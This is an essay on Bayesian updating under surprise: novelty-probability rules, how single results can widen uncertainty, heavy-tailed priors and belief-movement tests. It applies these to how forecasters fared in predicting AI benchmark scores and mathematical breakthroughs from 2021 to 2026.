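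In one of their examples, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. In the formal version, the cobra population starts at 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, and he expects the bounty to reduce it to 0. Instead it rises to 2, because people breed cobras for the money and some escape. His model gave this outcome a probability of zero, so he switches to one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty. Halpern and colleagues assume that his fallback is the correct model. Their theory describes how an agent switches models, but not how she comes up with the new one.

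An agent with a wrong model may also never be surprised. In another example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise without it. The sun always rises, so they never find out that they are wrong. Similarly, an engineer who always begins her prompts with the same elaborate instructions, and credits them for the system's success, won't find out whether they help until she leaves them out.

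An agent's beliefs can also be unstable without any surprises occurring. Suppose she believes that one of two ways of prompting a system works 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but does not know which is which. Both actually work 50 per cent of the time. Whichever she uses, the results will eventually persuade her that the other is better, so she keeps switching. Halpern and colleagues prove this for a decision problem of the same form. No single result is impossible under her beliefs, so she never turns to her fallback. A predictive check on both methods together would reveal the problem.

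Finally, Halpern and colleagues consider an agent who knows she may be missing something. She gives each action a probability of producing a result she cannot explain, even though she cannot say what that result would be, and she revises these probabilities with experience. They do not specify how she should revise them, but to do so she needs some idea of whether one surprise makes another more likely.

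### The chance of something new

Statisticians faced a similar problem when they tried to estimate how likely a naturalist is to find a new species. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, applies their work to a person who cannot name the things she has yet to encounter, but can still bet on whether the next one will be new. The best-known formula, often called the Pitman–Yor rule, uses the number of observations *n* and the number of different kinds *k* among them:

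probability that the next observation is of a new kind = (θ + σ*k*) ÷ (θ + *n*)

The number θ represents how strongly she expected novelty at the start, and σ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, represents how much past novelties raise her expectation of future ones. If she has already seen a kind *m* times, the probability that the next observation is of that kind is (*m* − σ) ÷ (θ + *n*).

Suppose an evaluator has recorded 20 abilities of three kinds, and sets θ to 1.

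| Value of σ | Chance that the next ability is of a new kind | After a further novelty | After a familiar ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

With σ at 0.5, one surprise makes her expect more surprises. If σ is 0, the number of kinds she has seen makes no difference, and the chance of novelty falls with every observation, whether or not it is new. In general, a novelty raises the chance of another only if σ is greater than the current chance. For example, a beginner with one observation and σ at 0.5 gives the next observation a 0.75 chance of being new. If it is new, she gives the one after that a 0.67 chance.

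The evaluator can use her records as evidence about σ. Suppose her three kinds appeared 12, 6 and 2 times. In 20 observations, she should have expected about eight kinds if σ is 0.5 and between three and four if σ is 0. Her record is about 16 times as probable under σ = 0 as under σ = 0.5. If she began with equal credence in the two values, she now gives the next ability a 0.052 chance of being new. If it is new, she gives the one after it a 0.058 chance, because she has shifted some credence towards the higher σ. So one new kind can make her think another is more likely, even when she mostly believes that past novelties are irrelevant.

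### New kinds of AI ability

A positive σ seems the better assumption for a stream of AI abilities. If θ is 1, an observer should expect only about ten kinds of ability in 10,000 observations when σ is 0, but about 224 when σ is 0.5. Wei and colleagues' catalogue alone has 137 abilities. New abilities also make others possible. For example, a model that learns to write programs can use them to do things it could not do directly. If σ is positive, an observer who has just seen an unforeseen kind of ability should usually expect the next one sooner than she did before.

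The argument can be challenged because the rule assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. Schipper justifies this for cases in which each observation arises in a similar way. Observations of AI abilities don't, since developers keep building larger models and testers look hardest where they last found something. Suppose that in one record of 20 observations, all three kinds appeared in the first three, while in another, the second and third kinds first appeared in the last two, just after the release of a new model. The rule gives a 0.12 chance of novelty in both cases, but most people would expect more surprises in the second.

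The answer also depends on how the evaluator counts. If she divides the same 20 abilities into eight kinds instead of three, the chance of novelty doubles from 0.12 to 0.24, and nobody has as settled an idea of what counts as a kind of ability as naturalists have of a species. If she keeps the three kinds but runs every test twice and counts the repeats as new observations, the chance halves to 0.06. Published reports favour novelties, so if she relies on them, she will undercount the familiar results and expect too many surprises.

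Schipper shows that the rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism, so discovering a new kind of ability doesn't change the relative probabilities of the known kinds. Steele and Stefánsson's objection applies here too. If an evaluator discovers that a model can search the internet, they should expect more correct answers to questions about recent events, but not necessarily more correct sums.

She could also use the rule to estimate the catch-all's prior, by counting explanations instead of abilities. If researchers have explained 20 earlier capabilities with three kinds of mechanism, the same formula gives a 0.12 chance that the next capability works in a new way. That figure is probably too low, because the capabilities researchers have explained are likely to be those with the most familiar mechanisms.

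## Does a surprise widen or narrow uncertainty?

Evidence makes an observer more certain on average, but a particular result can leave her less certain. This can happen even if her list of hypotheses is complete and she applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Whether a surprise widens or narrows her uncertainty depends on what she already believed about the system and the reliability of the test.

### The average and the single case

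Statisticians often measure uncertainty about a quantity by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The law of total variance describes how an observation is expected to change it:

prior variance = expected posterior variance + variance of the posterior mean

The law of total variance splits variance into two terms, which TU Berlin's *Conditional Variance and the Law of Total Variance* labels "unexplained" and "explained". The explained term cannot be negative, so an observer can never expect an observation to increase her variance. But the law only restricts the average over all possible results, so a particular result can still increase it.

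We can apply it to the evaluator in the worked example by counting the general method as 1 and its absence as 0. A credence of *p* in the method then has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at the start. A success, which she gave a probability of 0.135, raises the variance to 0.22, and a failure lowers it to 0.01. The probability-weighted average of these two variances is 0.04.

Entropy follows the same pattern. It starts at 0.47 bits, rises to 0.92 after the first success and falls to 0.18 after the second. Before the first problem, the evaluator expected its result to lower entropy to 0.20, because she thought failure was much more likely than success.

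*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on induction, overlooks this distinction. It equates the KL divergence between posterior and prior with a fall in entropy, and concludes that the posterior always contains less uncertainty than the prior. The evaluator's first success is a counterexample, because the divergence was 1.35 bits but her entropy rose by 0.45 bits. The divergence and the fall in entropy are equal only on average. Before the first problem, both had an expected value of 0.27 bits.

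With two hypotheses, uncertainty rises whenever the new credence is closer to one half than the old one. An evaluator who starts at 0.1 therefore becomes less certain if a result moves her credence to a value between 0.1 and 0.9, which requires a likelihood ratio between 1 and 81. The table shows the effect of changing her estimate of how often a system without the method would succeed.

| Chance of success without the general method | Shannon surprise of the first success (bits) | Entropy after one success (bits) | Entropy after two successes (bits) |
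|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.4 | 0.28 | below 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

In this example, the most surprising success is the only one that narrows her uncertainty straight away. It is strong enough evidence for the method to move her from being fairly sure of one hypothesis to being fairly sure of the other. The weaker evidence in the other rows leaves her in between.

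The evaluator was not necessarily too certain before the surprise widened her uncertainty. She gave a probability of 0.135 to a result that would make her less certain, and that result occurred. She would have reason to suspect overconfidence only if such results happened much more often than she expected. A reader argues otherwise in a comment on *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011), a post on Gelman's blog, claiming that an observer whose uncertainty widens must have been too certain before. The reader is right, though, that leaving out data that widen uncertainty would be self-deception.

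### News in the direction of the longer tail

The evaluator's case follows a more general rule. *The Inherent Nonlinearity in Learning* (Dew-Becker, Giglio and Molavi, 2025) studies an observer who receives a steady stream of noisy signals about some quantity. It shows that unexpected news changes her variance in proportion to the third moment of her beliefs, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean. The third moment is positive if the distribution has a longer tail above the mean than below it. News pointing towards the longer tail therefore widens her uncertainty, and news pointing away from it narrows it. *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (Dytso, Poor and Shamai, 2021) proves a similar result for a single observation.

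For a yes-or-no hypothesis held with credence *p*, the third central moment is the variance multiplied by 1 − 2*p*, so it changes sign at *p* = 0.5. Successes therefore widen the evaluator's uncertainty when *p* is 0.1, and failures widen it when *p* is 0.9, at least if each result is only weak evidence.

Dew-Becker and colleagues use the rule to explain stock market behaviour. If investors believe crashes are possible, their beliefs have a longer tail on the downside, so bad news should make them less certain and prices more volatile. In daily American data, the correlation between market returns and changes in volatility is −0.78.

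Someone who thinks an AI system is probably mediocre but might be very capable has a probability distribution with a longer tail on the upside. Impressive results will tend to make her less certain of the system's capability, while disappointing results will tend to make her more certain.

The same happens when she estimates a success rate instead of choosing between two hypotheses. The usual prior for a success rate is a beta distribution. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which act like counts of earlier successes and failures. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and its variance is

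*ab* ÷ ((*a* + *b*)² × (*a* + *b* + 1))

Cook (2026) proves in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* that a success narrows this distribution whenever *b* is at most twice *a*, meaning the prior odds against success are no more than 2 to 1. For any *b*, however, a success widens it if *a* is small enough. Suppose an evaluator sets *a* to 0.5 and *b* to 4.5, so that she expects a success rate of 0.1. Her standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.12. One success raises it to 0.16 and a second raises it to 0.17, but a third lowers it slightly. A failure on the first problem would have lowered it to 0.10.

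A surprise can raise the variance in a model of this kind. If an observer starts with equal credence in every success rate and sees three successes, her variance is 2/75. Three failures then raise it to 2/72. The post on Gelman's blog says that the variance can only fall, but a later comment corrects it.

Her distribution can widen without her losing information. In *Posterior variance* (2026), Cook points out that precision always increases in the beta model, even when variance does too. Precision here is *a* + *b*, which grows by one with every observation and determines how much weight her existing estimate gets against new data. After a surprising success she is less sure of the success rate, but the next result will count for a smaller share of her estimate than this one did.

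### Known and unknown noise

Many tests produce a score instead of a pass or fail. Suppose an evaluator expects a system's ability on some scale to be 10, with a variance of 2. A test score equals the true ability plus noise from the choice of questions, the wording of the prompts and luck.

If the noise has a normal distribution and she knows that its variance is 2, then the variance of her estimate after one score is

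1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2) = 1

The score does not appear in this formula. A score of 16 moves her estimate to 13 and a score of 10 leaves it unchanged, but she is equally certain in both cases. No score can widen her uncertainty, however surprising. TU Berlin describes this constancy as a special property of normal distributions.

An observer who has no account of how the system works will seldom know how much its scores vary, so she has to estimate the noise as well. A common choice is the normal-inverse-gamma prior, which Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, describes as typical for regression with normal errors. It has three parameters besides the expected level. κ states how many observations the expected level is worth, and α and β describe her beliefs about the noise, whose expected variance is β/(α − 1). After one score at a distance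 *d* from the expected level, the variance of her estimate is

(β + κ*d*² ÷ (2(κ + 1))) ÷ ((α − 1/2) × (κ + 1))

With κ = 1, α = 2 and β = 2, the expected variance of the noise and the prior variance of the level are both 2, as in the model with known noise. The formula simplifies to (2 + *d*²/4)/3.

| Distance of the score from 10 | New estimate if the score is above 10 | Variance with known noise | Variance with unknown noise |
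|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 13 | 1 | 3.67 |
| 10 | 15 | 1 | 9.00 |

Both models give the same estimate of the level but different degrees of certainty. If the noise is unknown, a score close to 10 suggests that the test is accurate, so she ends up more certain than she would be under the other model. A distant score suggests that the test is noisy, but her uncertainty widens only if the score is more than 4 points (two standard deviations) from her forecast of 10. She had given a score that far away a probability of about 5 per cent.

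The law of total variance still holds. Before the test, she expects *d*² to be 4, so her expected posterior variance is (2 + 1)/3 = 1, the same as with known noise. Her actual posterior variance will most likely be a little lower than this, but occasionally it will be much higher.

Further scores reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. If the system scores 16 three times in a row, her variance rises from 2 to 3.67 after the first score, then falls to 2.33 and 1.55. With known noise, it would be 0.5 after three scores. Three identical scores might suggest a very reliable test, but the normal-inverse-gamma prior can't fully take this into account, because it treats her initial guess of 10 as another noisy score. The gap between 10 and 16 therefore makes the test look unreliable, when she may simply have guessed badly.

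### Is the expectation wrong, or the result?

When a result is far from what an observer expected, she can blame either her expectation or the test. Under Bayes' rule, which one she should blame depends on the tails of two distributions, her prior and the test's error. A distribution has heavy tails if its probability falls slowly far from the centre. Ten units from its centre, a normal curve has less than a billionth of a billionth of its peak height. Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, a popular heavy-tailed alternative, still has about 1/3,400 of its peak height there.

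Suppose the evaluator's prior is centred on 0, the system scores 10, and her prior and the test noise both have a scale of 1.

| Prior | Test noise | What she believes afterwards | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The level is about 5 | 0.7 |
| Normal | Heavy-tailed | The level is about 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Heavy-tailed | Normal | The level is about 9.5 | 1.0 |
| Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed | The level is near 0.4 or near 9.6 | 4.3 |

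If both distributions are normal, she settles on a level that her prior and the test both made extremely improbable, and she is more confident than before. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of research on such conflicts and calls this compromise unrealistic when it disagrees with both sources. If only one distribution has heavy tails, she largely discards that source and believes the other. If both have equally heavy tails, her posterior has two peaks. Its mean is 5, but she thinks a level near 5 is much less likely than one near either peak.

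The formal theory began with work by the statisticians Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979. Gagnon illustrates it with a line fitted to 20 points. As he moves one point further and further from the rest, the line keeps tilting towards it if the model has normal errors. With Student's *t* errors, the line tilts at first, then moves back as the point loses its influence. However, the heavy-tailed model uses the data less efficiently when there are no outliers.

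The conflict can also come from the prior. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, define prior-data conflict as a case where the true value lies in the tails of the prior, and show that conclusions may then depend heavily on the observer's exact choice of prior. In *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2023), Gagnon assumes that the data are trustworthy and asks which priors lose their influence when they conflict with the data. A Student's *t* prior loses only part of its influence, and priors with even heavier tails can lose all of it. But most of them fail if the observer was so overconfident that the prior is almost a single point. For such cases, Gagnon proposes a prior whose tails never fall.

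Medical statisticians use a simpler method. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. The researchers used eight earlier trials to form a prior for how many patients improve on a placebo, so they needed only six placebo patients. Their prior was a beta distribution with *a* = 11 and *b* = 32, which has a mean of 0.26. One of the six improved, which fits the prior well. If all six had improved, the estimate would have risen only to 0.35.

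Weber and colleagues recommend adding a vague component to such a prior, weighted by the probability that the earlier trials are irrelevant. With a weight of 0.1 on a component that treats all rates as equally likely, six improvements out of six would raise the estimate to 0.85 and the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.15. An evaluator who bases her expectations on earlier AI models can do the same by stating the probability that the new model is unlike them.

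The agent should give heavier tails to whichever is more likely to be badly wrong, her prior expectation or the observed result. If a computer has checked the system's proof, the result is very unlikely to be wrong, so she should revise her expectation to fit it. If the result is a high score on a public test whose answers may have leaked, she should allow for heavy-tailed noise in the score. This approach is more selective than a tempered posterior, which discounts every result by the same factor.

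Two peaks can also appear without heavy tails. Another comment on Gelman's blog describes a computerised ability test in which a student gets some easy questions wrong and then answers difficult ones correctly. She may be a weak student who guessed well or a strong one who slipped. The variance of the estimate of her ability can rise as she gets more answers right, because they make it plausible that she is strong without yet ruling out that she is weak.

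### Why two observers can move apart

Uncertainty about the test can also make observers disagree more after seeing the same result. Suppose a sceptic expects a system's level to be 0, an optimist expects 4, and the system scores 8. If both have normal priors and know the noise is normal, and every variance is 1, they each move halfway to the score, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 2. If they instead allow for heavy-tailed noise, the sceptic moves by about 0.6 and the optimist by about 1.2. The gap grows to about 4.5 because the sceptic attributes more of the surprise to error.

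Armstrong, Heinle and Luneva (2019), in *Financial Information and Diverging Beliefs*, show that beliefs can diverge in this way only if observers already disagree and are unsure how precise the signal is. They tested their model on trading in American shares around earnings announcements. As the model predicts, trading increased after moderate surprises but less so after extreme ones, particularly when investors were unsure how precise the earnings figures were. Trading volume is only an indirect measure of disagreement. Still, under this model, a widening dispute over an AI result does not prove that either side is irrational.

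### How much should credences move?

An observer who changes her mind a great deal should, on average, be learning something. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this idea into a theorem. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a credence, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*). For any Bayesian observer and any kind of evidence,

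expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

For a single observation, this again follows from the law of total variance, because the variance of the posterior mean is the expected squared change in the credence. Before the evaluator's first problem, both sides are 0.05. Summing over observations extends the result to longer periods.

The theorem limits how often an evaluator should change her mind. If she starts at 0.1 and will eventually learn the truth, her expected total movement is 0.09. Movement can't be negative, so the chance that it reaches twenty times this amount, 1.8, is at most 5 per cent. Augenblick and Rabin lower that threshold to 1.64. A swing between 0.2 and 0.8 counts as 0.36, the square of the change, so five such swings exceed the threshold. An evaluator who is won over by every impressive demonstration and put off by every embarrassing failure is therefore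 probably overreacting, even if each change seemed reasonable at the time.

A single record of an observer's beliefs is not enough to show that they moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one slightly raises a voter's credence that he will win. These small steps can take her from one half to certainty with almost no total movement, because movement is measured as the sum of the squared changes in belief. An evaluator waiting for a system's first serious mistake is in the same position.

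Many records together can reveal both kinds of error. The beliefs of people who overreact to evidence or neglect their priors move too much, and those of people who underreact move too little. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20 per cent more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. On the betting exchange Betfair, they found that movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after removing very rapid price changes. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a survey of Americans' wage expectations and found that movement was 518 per cent of the reduction in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large excess.

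The theorem also has a version for estimates of a quantity, in which the expected squared change in the estimate equals the expected fall in its variance. Both are 1 in the test score example. To use this version, an observer must report her variance as well as her estimate, because a jump of 6 points is remarkable if she was sure of the level to within a point but not if she had hardly any idea.

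Both versions assume that the evaluator has a fixed list of hypotheses. If she thinks of a new explanation and recalculates her credences, the extra movement does not show that she overreacted. She should record such revisions separately, or they will look like overreaction when she reviews her forecasts.

### The level of an ability and its mechanism

An observer can become more certain of how well a system performs and less certain of how it does so. The evaluator who suspected a leak, for example, had credences of 0.1 in a general method, 0.05 in leaked answers and 0.85 in neither. The table tracks her uncertainty about this test, the explanation, and new problems, on which leaked answers would not help.

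| Successes so far | Standard deviation of the success rate on the test | Entropy over the three explanations (bits) | Standard deviation of the success rate on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

The first success makes her less certain about the success rate on this test, what produces it, and the success rate on new problems. After three successes, she is almost certain of the rate on this test, but less certain than at the start about what produces it. She has ruled out the explanation she first favoured, but the successes don't show which of the other two is right. She is therefore also less certain than at the start about new problems.

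If she reports only the first of these uncertainties, readers may assume that a precise score means the ability is well understood. A wide spread for new problems means her estimate includes very high ability as well as very low, which matters when she considers possible harm.

Learning how a system works can also widen uncertainty about how well it performs. Suppose an agent finds out that a system answers questions by searching the internet. She is now sure of the mechanism, but she may become less sure of the success rate, because it depends on what is online that day.

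## How well have people updated on surprising AI results?

Since 2021, forecasters have regularly recorded predictions of AI systems' scores on particular tests. Comparing these predictions with the results shows how much the results surprised them and whether their later forecasts improved.

### A contest that began in 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks (standard tests) by 30 June of each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from competitions for strong high-school students. The best score on it at the time was 6.9 per cent.

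For June 2022, the forecasters' central prediction was 12.7 per cent. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they thought a score above 20 per cent was extremely unlikely. The best system scored 50.3 per cent, which they had not expected until about 2025. They also predicted 57.1 per cent on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and the result was about 68 per cent. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected. Robustness, measured by how well systems recognise images altered to fool them, improved somewhat more slowly than they predicted.

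The developers announced the MATH result on 30 June, the date the forecasts were for. If they had waited a day, the best score on that date would still have been about 7 per cent, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, a forecast for a single date is a noisy test of someone's judgement. A forecaster who expected a jump but didn't know when it would come could reasonably have kept a low median, but she should also have given high scores a substantial probability, which the entrants did not do.

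Hypermind's interface was partly responsible, because on some questions it limited how wide a distribution entrants could draw. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90 per cent interval. But on MATH he had not reached the limit, and he was fairly sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, to predict the MATH score for 2026 with a tool that had no such limit. The actual 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

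### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. This time the best scores were 69.6 per cent on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and 86.4 per cent on MMLU, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better.

The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. In July 2022, a year after their first surprise, their median forecast for the next year's MMLU score was 72.5 per cent. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that just combining two existing models could probably reach about 74 per cent.

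Steinhardt had no mechanistic model of how a language model solves a competition problem, so he listed what developers were likely to try, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how much each would add. He forgot that the next models would also train on more data, but most of the improvements on his list happened, when he had expected only some to. An observer can therefore forecast an unexplained capability fairly well if she understands the people building the system.

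### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a larger exercise, a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity and related trends. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

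| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were less surprised. If the four outcomes were independent, an observer who started with even odds on which group understood AI progress better should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the improvement of language models. If she counts them as one piece of evidence of average strength, the odds are less than 3 to 1.

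Across the 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. For example, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. A superforecaster who has learned from such questions to expect little change will usually be right, but this habit may be why superforecasters did so badly on AI.

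### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, AI forecasters had seen several years of surprises. A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people what would happen by the end of 2025. Some gave 80 per cent intervals with their forecasts. The research group Epoch AI helped to analyse the answers. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

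| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
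| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

The median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, but forecasters expected too much on software repairs and were 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some ignored the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish scores implying that their models were good at hacking.

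Across the five benchmarks, about 81 per cent of the intervals contained the result, which is almost exactly the right share. The figure for OSWorld may be slightly off, because Epoch AI later corrected that result upwards. The intervals for revenue were much too narrow. The starting figure was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below the result.

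### The surprises of 2026

Forecasts beyond 2025 were less accurate. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined a panel of forecasters and predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel, but his forecast for the end of 2026 was still lower than the AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

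In explaining his error, Todd says that progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster trend would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. This can be a sensible point estimate, because it limits the error in either case. But if one of the trends is going to hold, the result is unlikely to fall halfway between them, and a good interval has to include the faster trend. Todd's intervals did not, and the results on FrontierMath and a programming benchmark were both well above them.

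His second reason is that he thought about scores on the wrong scale. On a curve of steady proportional growth, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. Because scores cannot pass 100 per cent, a better scale is the odds of solving a problem, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. FrontierMath scores rose from 2 per cent to 40.7 per cent in 2025, which is about a 34-fold increase in the odds. Nine more months at that rate would have given a score of 91 per cent, close to the actual 94.

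That calculation is easy to make in hindsight, and its result depends on the starting point. Someone who already knows the outcome can make almost any surprise look predictable by choosing where to start. Just after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24 per cent. Someone who measured the trend from that score would have predicted only 55 per cent by September 2026.

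Forecasters were even less accurate about unsolved problems in mathematics. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. In the latest survey, from December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium problems, in about 2054, as Todd reports. Experts surveyed a year later for Tetlock and Karger's (2025) *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* were more optimistic. Their median forecast was a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

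In mid-2025, the big news was that AI could match the best high-school students in mathematics. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that this is unprecedented in the history of science.

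A median date can make a forecast look worse than it was, because someone whose median is 28 years too late may still have thought an early solution was possible. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, someone whose median is 2054 gives about 4 per cent to a solution by September 2026, and someone who gives 60 per cent by 2040 gives about 5 per cent. For either of them, a solution by that date would be a surprise of between four and five bits. The respondents' real credences were probably lower, since most people expect AI to improve and would put more of the chance in later years.

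### Moving the median or widening the interval

A forecaster surprised by a result can move her median, widen her interval or do both. The 2022 tournament is one of the few cases in which people forecast the same quantity before and after a surprise. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55 per cent, although a system had just reached 50.3 per cent or was about to. They then raised their forecasts. One participant took the earlier result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

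They did not raise the upper end of their forecasts far enough. A correctly set 95th percentile leaves a 5 per cent chance of a higher result. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25 per cent chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, a 15 per cent chance that it would exceed the experts', and a 7 per cent chance that it would exceed Steinhardt's. The experts and Steinhardt had almost the same median, about 80 per cent, and differed mainly in the tail, where his 95th percentile was 97.5 per cent and theirs was 95. He attributes this to his practice in judging how wide an interval needs to be.

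People can also update too far. In the AI Digest survey, the median FrontierMath forecast made before OpenAI announced o3's result was about 30 per cent below the eventual score. The median forecast made afterwards was about 10 per cent above it, a smaller error, so the news still helped. The survey's overall median was accurate because it combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high.

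We can't tell whether the AI Digest respondents had widened their intervals after earlier surprises, because there are no earlier intervals from the same people. Fewer than four in ten gave an interval, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters. The 81 per cent figure also comes from only five outcomes. If one more benchmark had jumped as far as Cybench did, many respondents' intervals would have missed that same result.

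Forecasters seem to have corrected themselves mainly on the kind of question that had surprised them. AI Impacts ran its second survey in mid-2022, around the time of the MATH result. Planned Obsolescence notes that respondents still expected AI to need years to write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months. Likewise, the forecasters for 2025 had learned to expect rapid gains on benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas.

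Long-range forecasts have moved too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that in 2023 researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, a large revision for one year. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that rewording such questions can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median answer was 2116. Economic obstacles could explain some of the 69-year gap, but that is a long delay if machines can already do every task better.

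Neither survey can show whether researchers overreacted. Augenblick and Rabin's test compares the movement in people's credences with the fall in their uncertainty, so it needs repeated forecasts from the same people, preferably on questions that have since been settled. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few settled forecasts to judge how well calibrated anyone is about the arrival of human-level AI. Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't help much either, because in the 2022 tournament it had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk.

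### Should they have moved already?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed in 2023 that many people became much more worried about AI each time a company released a better model. This made sense for people who had not expected the improvement, but many had. Carlsmith argues that, by conservation of expected evidence, those who had expected it should already have been more worried.

He gives the example of someone who is 80 per cent sure that a future model will be "scary smart". She expects to put the risk of catastrophe at 50 per cent if it is and at 10 per cent if it isn't. Today she should put the risk at 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent. If she says 10 per cent because the model is still an abstraction to her, her present estimate is inconsistent with the ones she expects to make later.

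Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 65 per cent chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by 2070, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI by then. These figures implied that he would put the risk at only about 8 per cent once such systems arrived. When he imagined that situation, he realised he would be far more worried. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

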